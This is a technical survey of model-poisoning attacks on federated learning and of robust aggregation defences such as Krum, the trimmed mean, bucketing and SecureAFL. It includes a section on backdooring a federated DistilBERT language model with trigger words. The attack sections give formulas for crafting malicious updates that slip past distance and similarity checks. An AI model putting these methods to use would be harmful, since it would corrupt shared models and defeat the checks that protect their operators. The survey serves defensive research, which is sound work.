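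These updates do harm because they all push the average in the same direction. If 20 of 100 clients send this same update, they move the average by 0.2 × 500 = 100. The deviations of the 80 honest clients point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, so they move it by only about 45. The attackers can also push the same way every round, while the honest deviations change.

A smaller shift looks even more normal. If the attacker changes each parameter by 0.2, the poisoned update is 200 from the mean and about 539 from each honest update, so it is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another. A rule that picks the most typical update will therefore pick the poisoned one.

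Spreading the change evenly across the parameters lets the update pass both a check on distance and an inspection of individual parameters. If the attacker instead changed one parameter by 500 and left the others at the mean, the update would still pass the distance check, but anyone who looked at that parameter would see the problem.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this weakness into an attack. Defences at the time assumed that an attacker had to change at least some parameters by a large amount. Baruch and colleagues made a small change to all of them. Their attacker uses the honest updates of its own clients to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter, and every malicious client then sends

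μ + z·σ

for each parameter. With IID data the attacker's own clients are a fair sample of the rest, so it does not need to see anyone else's updates.

The number z sets the size of the shift. Baruch and colleagues choose it so that a few honest clients send values even further out than the malicious one. With 24 malicious clients among 50, the attacker needs two honest values beyond its own to make its value the median. In a normal distribution, two in 50 values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75. This is somewhat optimistic, because only 26 clients are honest and on average only about one of them sends a value that far out. The experiments used shifts of at most 1.5 standard deviations.

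One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and a model with about a million parameters that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. About 20% of the 51 clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by a relative 66% under Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. It fell by a relative 45%, to about 33%, under a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

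Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%. It diluted the malicious shift with all the honest updates, whereas Krum used a malicious update in full. Averaging still isn't safe, because the attacker can have one client send an oversized update in case the server uses no defence.

The method can also plant a backdoor. Baruch and colleagues trained a model to misclassify any picture with a bright square in its corner, and limited each parameter's shift to 0.2 standard deviations. With 12 malicious clients among 51, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures containing the square under three robust aggregation rules. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to between 52% and 56%, which an operator training a new model might not find suspicious.

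### Pushing against the direction of training

*A Little Is Enough* shifts every parameter by the same number of standard deviations, whichever way training is moving it. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, pushed each parameter against the direction in which honest training would move it. Their attacker tries to make this sum as large as possible:

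s₁·(w₁ − w₁′) + s₂·(w₂ − w₂′) + … + s_d·(w_d − w_d′)

Here d is the number of parameters, w₁ is the value the first parameter would have without an attack after the round, and w₁′ is its value with the attack. The sign s₁ is 1 if honest training would increase the first parameter and −1 if it would decrease it.

The best malicious update depends on the server's rule for combining updates. In the earlier example, the four honest values were 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2. Suppose the server uses a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. If a fifth client sends 0.8, the server drops 0.8 and 1.2 and averages the rest to 1.0, instead of the honest 1.05. Sending −20 would give the same result but make the attacker easier to find, so Fang and colleagues send values just beyond the honest extremes.

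To get past Krum, an attacker starts from the current shared model and moves each parameter the wrong way by the same amount, halving that amount until Krum would select the result. Krum selects an update that has close neighbours, so the attacker's other clients send near-copies of the malicious one.

Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious, on non-IID data. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the share of digits it got wrong was:

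| Server's rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Crafted updates, attacker sees only its own clients | Crafted updates, attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Under Krum, an attacker who saw only its own clients did almost as much damage as one who saw everything. Fang and colleagues also tried random updates drawn from the same distribution as the honest ones, but these had practically no effect, as the million-parameter example would suggest, because random deviations largely cancel out.

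The attacks did not violate the robust rules' mathematical guarantees. Those guarantees describe how fast the error shrinks as the clients gather more data, but they leave out constant factors, which Fang and colleagues point out can make a large difference to a real model's accuracy.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Fang and colleagues' attacks work best when the attacker knows which rule the server uses. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, presented two attacks that do not need this knowledge. The attacker starts from b, the average of the honest updates it knows, and moves a distance γ in a fixed harmful direction p:

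x = b + γ·p

The direction p may, for example, be the opposite of b. The attacker then looks for the largest γ that keeps the malicious update x among the honest updates u₁, u₂ and so on. The two attacks define "among" differently:

- **Min-Max:** x is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so maxᵢ ‖x − uᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖.
- **Min-Sum:** the squared distances from x to all the honest updates add up to no more than the same sum for the most remote honest update, so Σᵢ ‖x − uᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖².

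In the million-parameter example, honest updates are about 707 apart. With Min-Max, the attacker can move 500 from the mean, because √(500² + 500²) is about 707. If the honest average has length 250, a step of 500 in the opposite direction ends at −b, the reverse of the honest average. Distance checks that would catch a sign-flip in a small model can therefore miss one in a large model. Under plain averaging, a minority of such updates would only slow training, but a rule that selects a single update could move the model backwards if it selected a poisoned one.

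Non-IID data lets the attacker move further from the mean without standing out. Suppose two honest base stations have unusual traffic, and each lies 1,500 from the mean in an unrelated direction. They are then about 2,121 apart, and under Min-Max the attacker can move 1,500 instead of 500. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the differences between clients to measure what attackers can do. It also introduces Trapsetter, an attack that lowered accuracy by 8–10% more than other leading attacks.

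Shejwalkar and Houmansadr usually made 20% of the clients malicious. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, where the attacker saw only its own clients' data, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and *A Little Is Enough* reduced it by 30.0. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attacks reduced it by 45.6 points when the attacker knew the server's rule for combining updates and by 44.5 when it didn't. Keeping the rule secret would therefore have preserved only 1.1 points of accuracy.

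The attacks did much less damage on MNIST, where even one designed for the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by only 11.0 points. Direction also matters. In an attack on Krum, moving poisoned updates directly away from the honest average improved the MNIST model's accuracy.

The weakness of all these attacks is that the malicious clients deviate in the same direction. In the million-parameter example, an honest update is 500 from the mean, but only about 0.5 of that lies along any direction fixed in advance. The malicious update has all 500 along one direction, so measuring the updates along that direction would immediately expose it. The server isn't given the direction, but it can search for the one in which the updates vary most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built a defence on this principle.

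### Copying the relationships between honest updates

Honest updates also resemble one another in patterns. Two base stations beside stadiums may send similar updates, while a station beside a factory sends something different. A malicious update of normal length can still stand out if it fits none of these patterns, so several attacks on edge networks are designed to reproduce them.

Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, use a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a network of relationships into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The attack has three steps:

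1. The attacker overhears the models that honest clients send by radio, and calculates the cosine similarity between each pair. This gives a graph in which the clients are points and the similarities are the links between them.
2. The attacker trains the autoencoder to rebuild the graph in a slightly altered form. The training rewards changes that increase the shared model's error, and a penalty keeps the malicious model close to the shared one.
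3. The attacker mathematically separates the honest models from their original links and recombines them using the altered links. The malicious model is thus essentially a new mixture of real ones.

The attacker needs no training data for this. Li, Hu and colleagues apply a variant to networks of small connected devices in *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to language models in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated LLMs in CyberEdge Networks*. Their targeted attack makes the model classify business news as sport when it contains words such as "stock" or "profit".

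| Attack | Clients | Model and data | Check the attack faced | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | 5 to 25 honest, one or more malicious | Support vector machines (a simple kind of classifier) on three image datasets | Distance from the shared model | With 15 honest clients, accuracy fell by about 20% on MNIST, 37% on Fashion-MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10 |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | 5 honest, 2 or 3 malicious | Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST | Distance from the shared model | Accuracy swung between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10, and between 50% and 80% on Fashion-MNIST |
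| Cai and colleagues | 4 honest, 2 malicious | DistilBERT, a small language model, on news articles | Cosine similarity, with a threshold that adapts each round | Up to 47% of the targeted articles misclassified, with overall accuracy between 83% and 86.5% |

In both image studies, the malicious models were closer to the shared model than the honest ones were. A server that discards distant models would therefore discard honest clients' models first. But a server could also look for models that are unusually close. Both studies measured distances and did not run the attack against a rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean, so they don't show how well those rules would work against it. Li, Hu and colleagues also do not report accuracy without an attack, so their figures show that training became unstable but not how much accuracy fell.

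The need to overhear honest models is a bigger limitation. When Li, Zheng and colleagues let the attacker listen to 25 devices instead of 3, accuracy fell by a further 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset. Working encryption would block most of the information the attack uses, though Li, Zheng and colleagues point out that researchers have broken some widely used internet encryption. Cai and colleagues' method also begins by collecting honest clients' updates.

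In the language-model test, the malicious updates had average similarity scores of only 0.19 to 0.21 and still passed. Honest updates can score this low too. In the million-parameter example, if the part that all honest updates share has length 250, the cosine similarity between two honest updates is 250²/(250² + 500²) = 0.2. A server that required a much higher score would therefore reject honest clients.

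The test is weak evidence about large language models, though. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, the task was sorting articles into four topics rather than generating text, and a third of the clients were malicious. In their survey of defences, Cai and colleagues also mention FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too alike, and note that attackers can evade it by randomising superficial parts of their updates.

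### Behaving well to earn trust

Some servers keep a record of each client's behaviour. Adaptive federated averaging, one of the rules that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked, reduces a client's weight whenever it discards that client's update, and maintains or raises the weight otherwise. An attacker can exploit this by having its clients send honest updates until they have a good record.

Suppose a server scores each update from 0 to 1 and trusts a client according to its average score. A client that scores 1 for nine rounds and 0 in the tenth still has an average of 0.9. The server can react faster by giving recent rounds more weight, but this also penalises honest clients more for one unusual round.

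Cai and colleagues had the malicious clients behave normally in the first of 13 rounds, when the model misclassified fewer than 2% of the targeted articles. That rate rose to as much as 47% once the attack began. However, the defence as they describe it calculates its threshold from the updates it has just received and keeps no record of past behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the early good behaviour helped.

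Keeping a record of past updates can also help a server detect an attacker. Baruch and colleagues observed that the defences they studied judged each round separately, which suits an attack that makes the same small change every time. If a server added up each client's deviations over many rounds, those of an honest client with IID data would largely cancel out, while the attacker's would accumulate. Detection is harder with non-IID data, because an honest client such as the base station beside the stadium also deviates consistently.

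### Backdoors for rare inputs

An attacker can also avoid attention by choosing errors that nobody is likely to test for. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs that look easy to classify but rarely occur in the training or test data. These inputs trigger the backdoor themselves, so the attacker does not have to add a pattern to them.

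For an intrusion detector, the trigger might be traffic from an old industrial protocol that only a few factories still use. The attacker labels attacks that use that protocol as normal. Most honest clients have no such traffic, so their updates can't counteract the false labels.

An attacker can also keep the poisoned update close to the honest ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe a method that uses projected gradient descent. The attacker trains its model on the poisoned examples and, whenever the model moves further than a set limit from the shared model, pulls it back to that limit. A model with many parameters can often learn a few rare exceptions without moving far. Wang and colleagues planted such backdoors in systems for image classification, text recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis, although the attacker had to tune the attack carefully.

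They also proved that a model robust to backdoors must be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model. Protecting models against adversarial examples was itself a major open problem. They also showed that a server is unlikely to detect a backdoor by examining the model if it has only a realistic amount of computing time, or can see only the model's outputs and gradients. Both results concern the general case, so an operator may still be able to find a particular backdoor, especially if it can guess which rare inputs an attacker would choose and test the model on them.

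## How far do robust aggregation rules protect the model?

An edge server can replace FedAvg's average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a few deviant updates can move the model. These rules stop the crudest attacks, and researchers have proved bounds on the remaining harm. But the server can judge clients only by their updates, so the rules can also discard updates from an honest client whose data is unusual.

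### The rules and what they cost

In the formulas below, n is the number of clients, f is the number of attackers the server should withstand, d is the number of parameters and xᵢ is the update from client i.

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values it received for parameter k and takes the middle one:

uₖ = median(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ)

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server removes a share β of the values at the top and the same share at the bottom, then averages the rest:

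uₖ = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)·n)

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple and fast, but not optimal for models with many parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) quantifies this weakness. If honest updates vary by at most σ in any one direction and a share ε of the clients is malicious, either rule can be wrong by about σ√(εd) in a model with d parameters, while the best methods are wrong by about σ√ε. Because small errors in every parameter add up, the error of either rule can be about a thousand times that of the best methods in a model with a million parameters.

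The geometric median treats each update as a point in space. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) defines it as the point v with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the updates:

v = the point that minimises α₁‖v − x₁‖ + α₂‖v − x₂‖ + … + αₙ‖v − xₙ‖

The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and can all be equal. No formula gives v directly, so the server starts with a guess and improves it. It divides each client's weight by the distance between that client's update and the guess, then averages the updates using these new weights to get the next guess. Distant updates therefore count for little. *FedSECA* (2024) repeated this step three times per round.

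Krum picks a single update and discards the rest. Its inventors, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first considered picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that. Suppose five honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0, and one attacker sends −100. Its partner sends −15.8, which is exactly the average of all seven values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −15.8. Krum avoids this by counting only the nearest neighbours of each update:

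s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

The server uses the update with the lowest score. With f set to 2, each score counts only three neighbours. The value −15.8 is more than 16 away from every honest value, so it gets a high score and the server picks an honest one.

Multi-Krum calculates the same scores but averages the m updates with the lowest ones. Krum is the case m = 1.

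Bulyan adds a check on individual parameters. *FedGraM* (2025) gives its steps:

1. The server runs another rule, such as Krum, and moves the update closest to the result into a selected set. It repeats this with the remaining updates until the set holds θ = n − 2f of them.
2. For each parameter, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the θ − 2f values closest to it.

Bulyan's check on each parameter catches an update that hides one very large change among a million normal values, which a distance check can miss. But Bulyan needs many honest clients. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the requirement as n ≥ 4f + 3, where n is the total number of clients and f is the number that may be malicious.

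Norm clipping discards nothing. The server shortens any update longer than a limit C and then takes the average:

xᵢ becomes xᵢ · min(1, C/‖xᵢ‖)

The direction stays the same, so f attackers can still move the average, but by no more than f·C/n per round.

| Rule | What the operator must choose in advance | Most attackers it can withstand among 100 clients | Computing time grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
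| Median | Nothing | 49 | n·d |
| Trimmed mean | β, at least the share of attackers | 49 | n·log n·d |
| Geometric median | How precisely to approximate it | 49 | n·d, for each repetition |
| Krum | f | 48 | n²·d |
| Multi-Krum | f and m | 48 | n²·d |
| Bulyan with Krum | f | 24 | At least n²·d |
| Norm clipping | C | No fixed number; harm grows with each attacker | n·d |

Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, which matters for large federations. With 100 clients and a model of a million parameters, Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates, which takes about 5 billion subtractions. With 1,000 clients, it takes about 500 billion.

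The operator usually has to guess f, the number of malicious clients. If it guesses too high, the server throws away more honest updates than necessary. If it guesses too low, the rule can fail completely. Suppose three honest clients send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, two attackers send −20, and the server trims only one value from each end. The trimmed mean is then (−20 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3, or about −6. The median of the same five values is 0.9.

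### An attacker's −20 and an honest 5.0

In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, and an attacker's −20 lowered the average to −3.16. The table shows each rule's result for those values, and its result if the fifth client is instead an honest device with unusual data that sends 5.0. The operator has set f to 1, m to 4 and the clipping limit to 2.

| Rule | Fifth client is an attacker and sends −20 | Fifth client is honest and sends 5.0 |
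|---|---|---|
| *Average of the honest clients* | *1.05* | *1.84* |
| Plain average | −3.16 | 1.84 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Norm clipping | 0.44 | 1.24 |

Krum gives the updates 1.0 and 1.1 the same score, and Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the client with the lowest identifier. Bulyan is left out because it needs at least seven clients to withstand one attacker.

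Every rule except the plain average withstands the −20, although clipping lets the attacker cancel more than half of the honest change. But the median, the trimmed mean and both versions of Krum also discard the honest 5.0. So does the geometric median, because for a single parameter it is the ordinary median. Multi-Krum gives the same result in both columns, so the model would learn nothing from the fifth device.

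The same thing happens in real training. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, with 20 clients and no attacker. With IID data, every rule they tried reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the clients held different digits, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the median to 80.4%. Those models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

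An operator that adopts one of these rules as a precaution may therefore lose accuracy every day, even when no attack occurs. An intrusion detector would become less accurate on the rare kinds of traffic that only a few base stations handle.

### Why the honest clients must be in the majority

When fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median always stays within the range of the honest values, because there are too few malicious values to push it outside. This protection disappears once half the clients are malicious. If five clients send values near 1 and five send values near −1, no aggregation rule can identify the honest group from these values alone, because either group could have sent either set.

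This limit counts clients, not people or data, so a Sybil attacker can reach a majority with fake clients alone.

Honest clients also have to be the majority among those that take part in each round. If 20% of a large population of phones is malicious and the server picks ten phones at random each round, attackers will make up at least half of the ten in about 3% of rounds. Larger samples make this much less likely but use more radio capacity.

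### The error that no rule can remove

The limit that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved means that differences between honest clients leave an error even when most clients are honest. To see why, suppose a server knows that at most two of its ten clients are malicious, and it receives these values:

- −3 from clients 1 and 2
- 1 from clients 3 to 8
- 5 from clients 9 and 10

The honest average is 0 if clients 9 and 10 are the attackers, and 2 if clients 1 and 2 are. The server can't distinguish the two cases, so its best choice is 1, which is off by 1 either way. Any other answer is further off in one of the cases.

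Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any training algorithm leaves an error at least proportional to δζ², where δ is the share of malicious clients and ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. (A gradient is the direction and steepness of the loss, from which a client calculates its update.) More training does not reduce this error, and neither does more data per client if the clients' data follows different distributions. With IID data, however, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the errors of the median and the trimmed mean shrink as each client gathers more records.

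Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proved how close a server can get to this limit. They describe each rule by a robustness coefficient, κ. The squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is never more than κ times the honest updates' variance, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. If the server uses such a rule in every round, the final model satisfies

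‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T

The symbols mean:

- g is the gradient of the honest clients' average loss at the final model. It is zero when no small change to the model would reduce that loss.
- κ is the robustness coefficient of the server's rule.
- G² is the largest variance of the honest clients' gradients at any point in training. It is zero if they all hold the same data.
- L limits how quickly the gradients can change as the model changes.
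- ℓ₀ is the honest clients' average loss at the start, and ℓ* is the lowest it could ever be.
- T is the number of rounds.

The last term shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the 4κG² term remains. The theorem assumes that each honest client computes one exact gradient from all its data in each round, whereas FedAvg's clients usually take several steps on small batches.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). In the ten-client example this is 2/6, or 1/3. If clients 9 and 10 are the attackers, the honest values have a variance of 3, and 1/3 × 3 gives exactly the unavoidable squared error of 1. For 100 clients, and leaving out constant factors, the coefficients in *Fixing by Mixing* work out as follows:

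| Rule | 5 attackers | 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| Median and geometric median | 1.11 | 1.78 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient falls almost to zero when there are few attackers, but the other rules' coefficients stay above 1. This fits the digit experiment, in which Krum and both medians lost accuracy even with no attackers.

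Strongly non-IID data also lowers the number of attackers that any algorithm can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the variance of honest gradients grow with the size of the average gradient, up to G² + B²‖g‖². They proved that no algorithm can then guarantee anything unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

When B is zero, this is the familiar limit of one half. When B² is 2, it is a quarter. Below the limit, the honest clients' average loss can still end up above its minimum by at least

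(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)·f) · G²

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves around its lowest point. The middle fraction grows very fast near the limit. With 100 clients and B² equal to 1, it is 0.5 for 20 attackers, 3 for 30 and 33 for 33.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that each held images of only one digit. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even though the attackers only flipped the signs of their updates. An operator whose clients hold very different data therefore shouldn't count on robust aggregation to withstand close to 49 attackers in 100.

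Training can avoid these limits if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. The honest clients' gradients then all shrink to zero as training succeeds, so G is zero and no error has to remain. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model, provided the clients' differences are small enough for the share of attackers. They expect many large neural networks to be able to fit the data this well. A perfect fit would be impossible if two base stations had contradictory records, such as identical traffic labelled as an attack at one and as normal at the other.

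Two gaps in the theory matter to an operator. The first is that these guarantees concern the honest clients' average loss, which a backdoor barely changes, so a server could satisfy the bound and still end up with a backdoored model.

A guarantee also may not cover the model in question. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum holds only if the average honest update is long compared with the spread of honest updates around it. In the earlier million-parameter example, honest updates lie a distance of 500 from their average. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, that average would have to be longer than about 18,000 for the proof to apply, but its length is only 250. This helps to explain how attacks such as *A Little Is Enough* could defeat Krum without contradicting its proof.

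### Momentum exposes small, steady shifts

Much of the spread between honest updates is random, because each client trains on a different small batch every round. Momentum averages out part of this noise. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each honest client sends a running average:

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the share β in the trimmed mean. With β = 0.9, the result is roughly an average of the last ten gradients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), an earlier paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, introduced this as a defence.

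If the noise is independent from round to round and the model changes slowly, a β of 0.9 reduces random deviations to about 23% of their size. In the million-parameter example, honest updates would then lie about 115 from their mean instead of 500. An attacker that shifts its update by 500 in the same direction every round would stand out. To hide, it would have to reduce the shift to about 115, too small to reverse an honest average of length 250.

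Momentum does not remove lasting differences between clients, such as those between a stadium's traffic and a factory's. It also suits only clients that take part regularly, because a phone that joins once a week would be adding its new gradient to an average of gradients computed on an outdated model.

*Learning from History* combined momentum with centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a guess v at the honest average, instead of its length:

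result = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The guess v can be the previous round's result, and τ is the limit. In the five-client example with v = 1 and τ = 1, the result is 0.84 when the fifth client is an attacker sending −20 and 1.24 when it is an honest device sending 5.0. The attacker therefore does little harm, and the honest device keeps some influence. Centred clipping lost no accuracy in the digit experiment without attackers. However, its proof covers only up to 10% malicious clients, and the operator has to choose τ without knowing how much honest updates vary.

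### Mixing the updates first

In bucketing, the server randomly sorts the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies another aggregation rule to the averages. With s updates per group, the variance between honest groups is s times smaller than between individual honest updates. However, one attacker spoils its whole group, so the malicious share can become up to s times as large. With 25 clients in pairs, five attackers can spoil five of the 13 groups, which raises their share from 20% to 38%.

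Karimireddy and colleagues ran two tests of pairs on non-IID digits. One was the experiment without attackers described above. In the other, five of the 25 clients were malicious and all copied the same honest client, so its data counted six times. The copies are genuine updates, so no server can identify them as malicious by their content. They divided the digits differently in the two tests, so the figures are comparable only within each test.

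| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, with pairs | Five copying attackers | Five copying attackers, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Using pairs recovered most of the accuracy that the medians had lost when there was no attacker, with almost no extra computation. Plain averaging did best against the copying attack only because that attack is mild, and it would still fail against a single value of −20.

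Random grouping is less reliable against stronger attacks. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. They proved that this lowers a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(n − f)·(κ + 1), which is close to the best possible when attackers are few. Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum.

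They compared the two methods on very unevenly distributed digits, with four attackers among 17 clients, momentum in every run and five different attacks. The table gives each combination's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
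| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Nearest-neighbour mixing clearly had the best worst-case result, and bucketing made the geometric median worse. But even the best combination lost 19 percentage points of accuracy on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. The figures also overstate the protection, because they are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and an operator can find that point only with reliable test data.

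Mixing doesn't restore the influence of the honest 5.0 either. With five clients and f set to 1, it replaces each of the four ordinary values with their average, 1.05, and replaces 5.0 with 2.075. The median is then 1.05, which is further from the true average of 1.84 than the median without mixing, 1.1.

### New work on Multi-Krum and on weighting by direction

Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it keeps more of the honest updates, but for years it had less theory behind it. In February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues proved bounds on its robustness coefficient in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They present this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which holds for the measure they use. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a slightly adapted version resilient under an earlier measure,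 for any honest majority.

Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest coefficient that holds for every possible set of updates. For 100 clients and ten attackers, their formulas put it in these ranges:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.13 | – |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 updates | 0.50 | 2.62 |

A lower κ* means less lasting error, so Multi-Krum has the better guarantee. The ranges overlap, though, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum in this case. The upper limit is lowest when the server averages n − f updates, which supports keeping as many updates as possible. These are worst-case calculations. The paper reports no training experiments, but it cites earlier ones in which Multi-Krum was more robust and faster to train.

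A different approach keeps every update but turns it towards a direction that the server considers right. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, measure how far an update x diverges from a reference direction r, and then correct it:

λ = c·(1 − cosine similarity of x and r)

corrected update = (1 − λ)·x + λ·(‖x‖/‖r‖)·r

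The operator chooses c between 0 and 1. Suppose c is 0.5 and r is (3, 4). An attacker's reversed update, (−3, −4), has a similarity of −1, so λ is 1 and the correction replaces the update with r. An honest but unusual update of (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, so λ is 0.5 and the correction changes the update to (3.5, 0.5). The honest client keeps some influence, whereas Krum might have discarded its update.

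In the basic version, DRAG, the reference is a running average of past updates, and the clients correct their own updates. DRAG is meant for honest clients with non-IID data, since an attacker would skip the correction. The version for hostile settings, BR-DRAG, calculates the reference from a small, vetted dataset on the server and also adjusts the length of each update.

Xiao and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They report that BR-DRAG withstood very uneven data and high proportions of malicious clients better than the geometric median and FLTrust, another defence that uses trusted data. They also proved that BR-DRAG converges under a looser limit on the share of attackers than usual. This is consistent with the honest-majority limit, because the trusted dataset gives the server information that does not come from the clients.

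### Clients that report late

All the rules that compare updates need a batch of them, preferably calculated from the same model. Wireless clients often can't provide this. A sensor may sleep to save its battery, and a phone may lose coverage halfway through a round. The server can wait for the slowest client, which delays the whole round, or drop the slow clients and lose their data.

Training under Krum can stop if the server fills gaps with zeros, as Blanchard and colleagues' server does for clients that send nothing. In the million-parameter example with an honest average of length 250, an all-zero update is about 559 from each honest update, while honest updates are about 707 from one another. Krum would therefore select the all-zero update, and the model would not change.

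In asynchronous federated learning, the server changes the model as soon as any one update arrives. This avoids the waiting, but leaves no other updates to compare with or to dilute a poisoned one. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, rebuild a batch by estimating what the absent clients would have sent. When an update arrives, the server does the following:

1. It divides the change in the client's update since its last report by the change in the model between the two versions the client used. If this ratio is above the 80th percentile of all the ratios so far, the server rejects the update as too abrupt.
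2. It estimates a current update for every other client. It starts from the client's last update and adjusts it for how the model has changed since, using the way that client's updates responded to earlier changes.
3. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates, together with the new update if that passed the check.

For example, suppose a client last sent an update of 0.8 for a parameter when its value was 2.0, and the client's updates have tended to fall by 0.5 for each unit the parameter rises. If the parameter is now 2.4, the server estimates the client's current update as 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. For a model with a million parameters, the full calculation would need a matrix with a trillion entries, so SecureAFL approximates the calculation from the last three recorded changes.

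Gao and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, on moderately non-IID data. Clients worked from models up to ten rounds old. On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that the model got wrong was:

| Attack | No defence | Zeno++, which uses trusted data | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Flipped labels | 37% | 32% | 29% |
| Flipped signs | 48% | 33% | 29% |
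| Min-Max | 84% | 34% | 32% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 86% | 32% | 35% |

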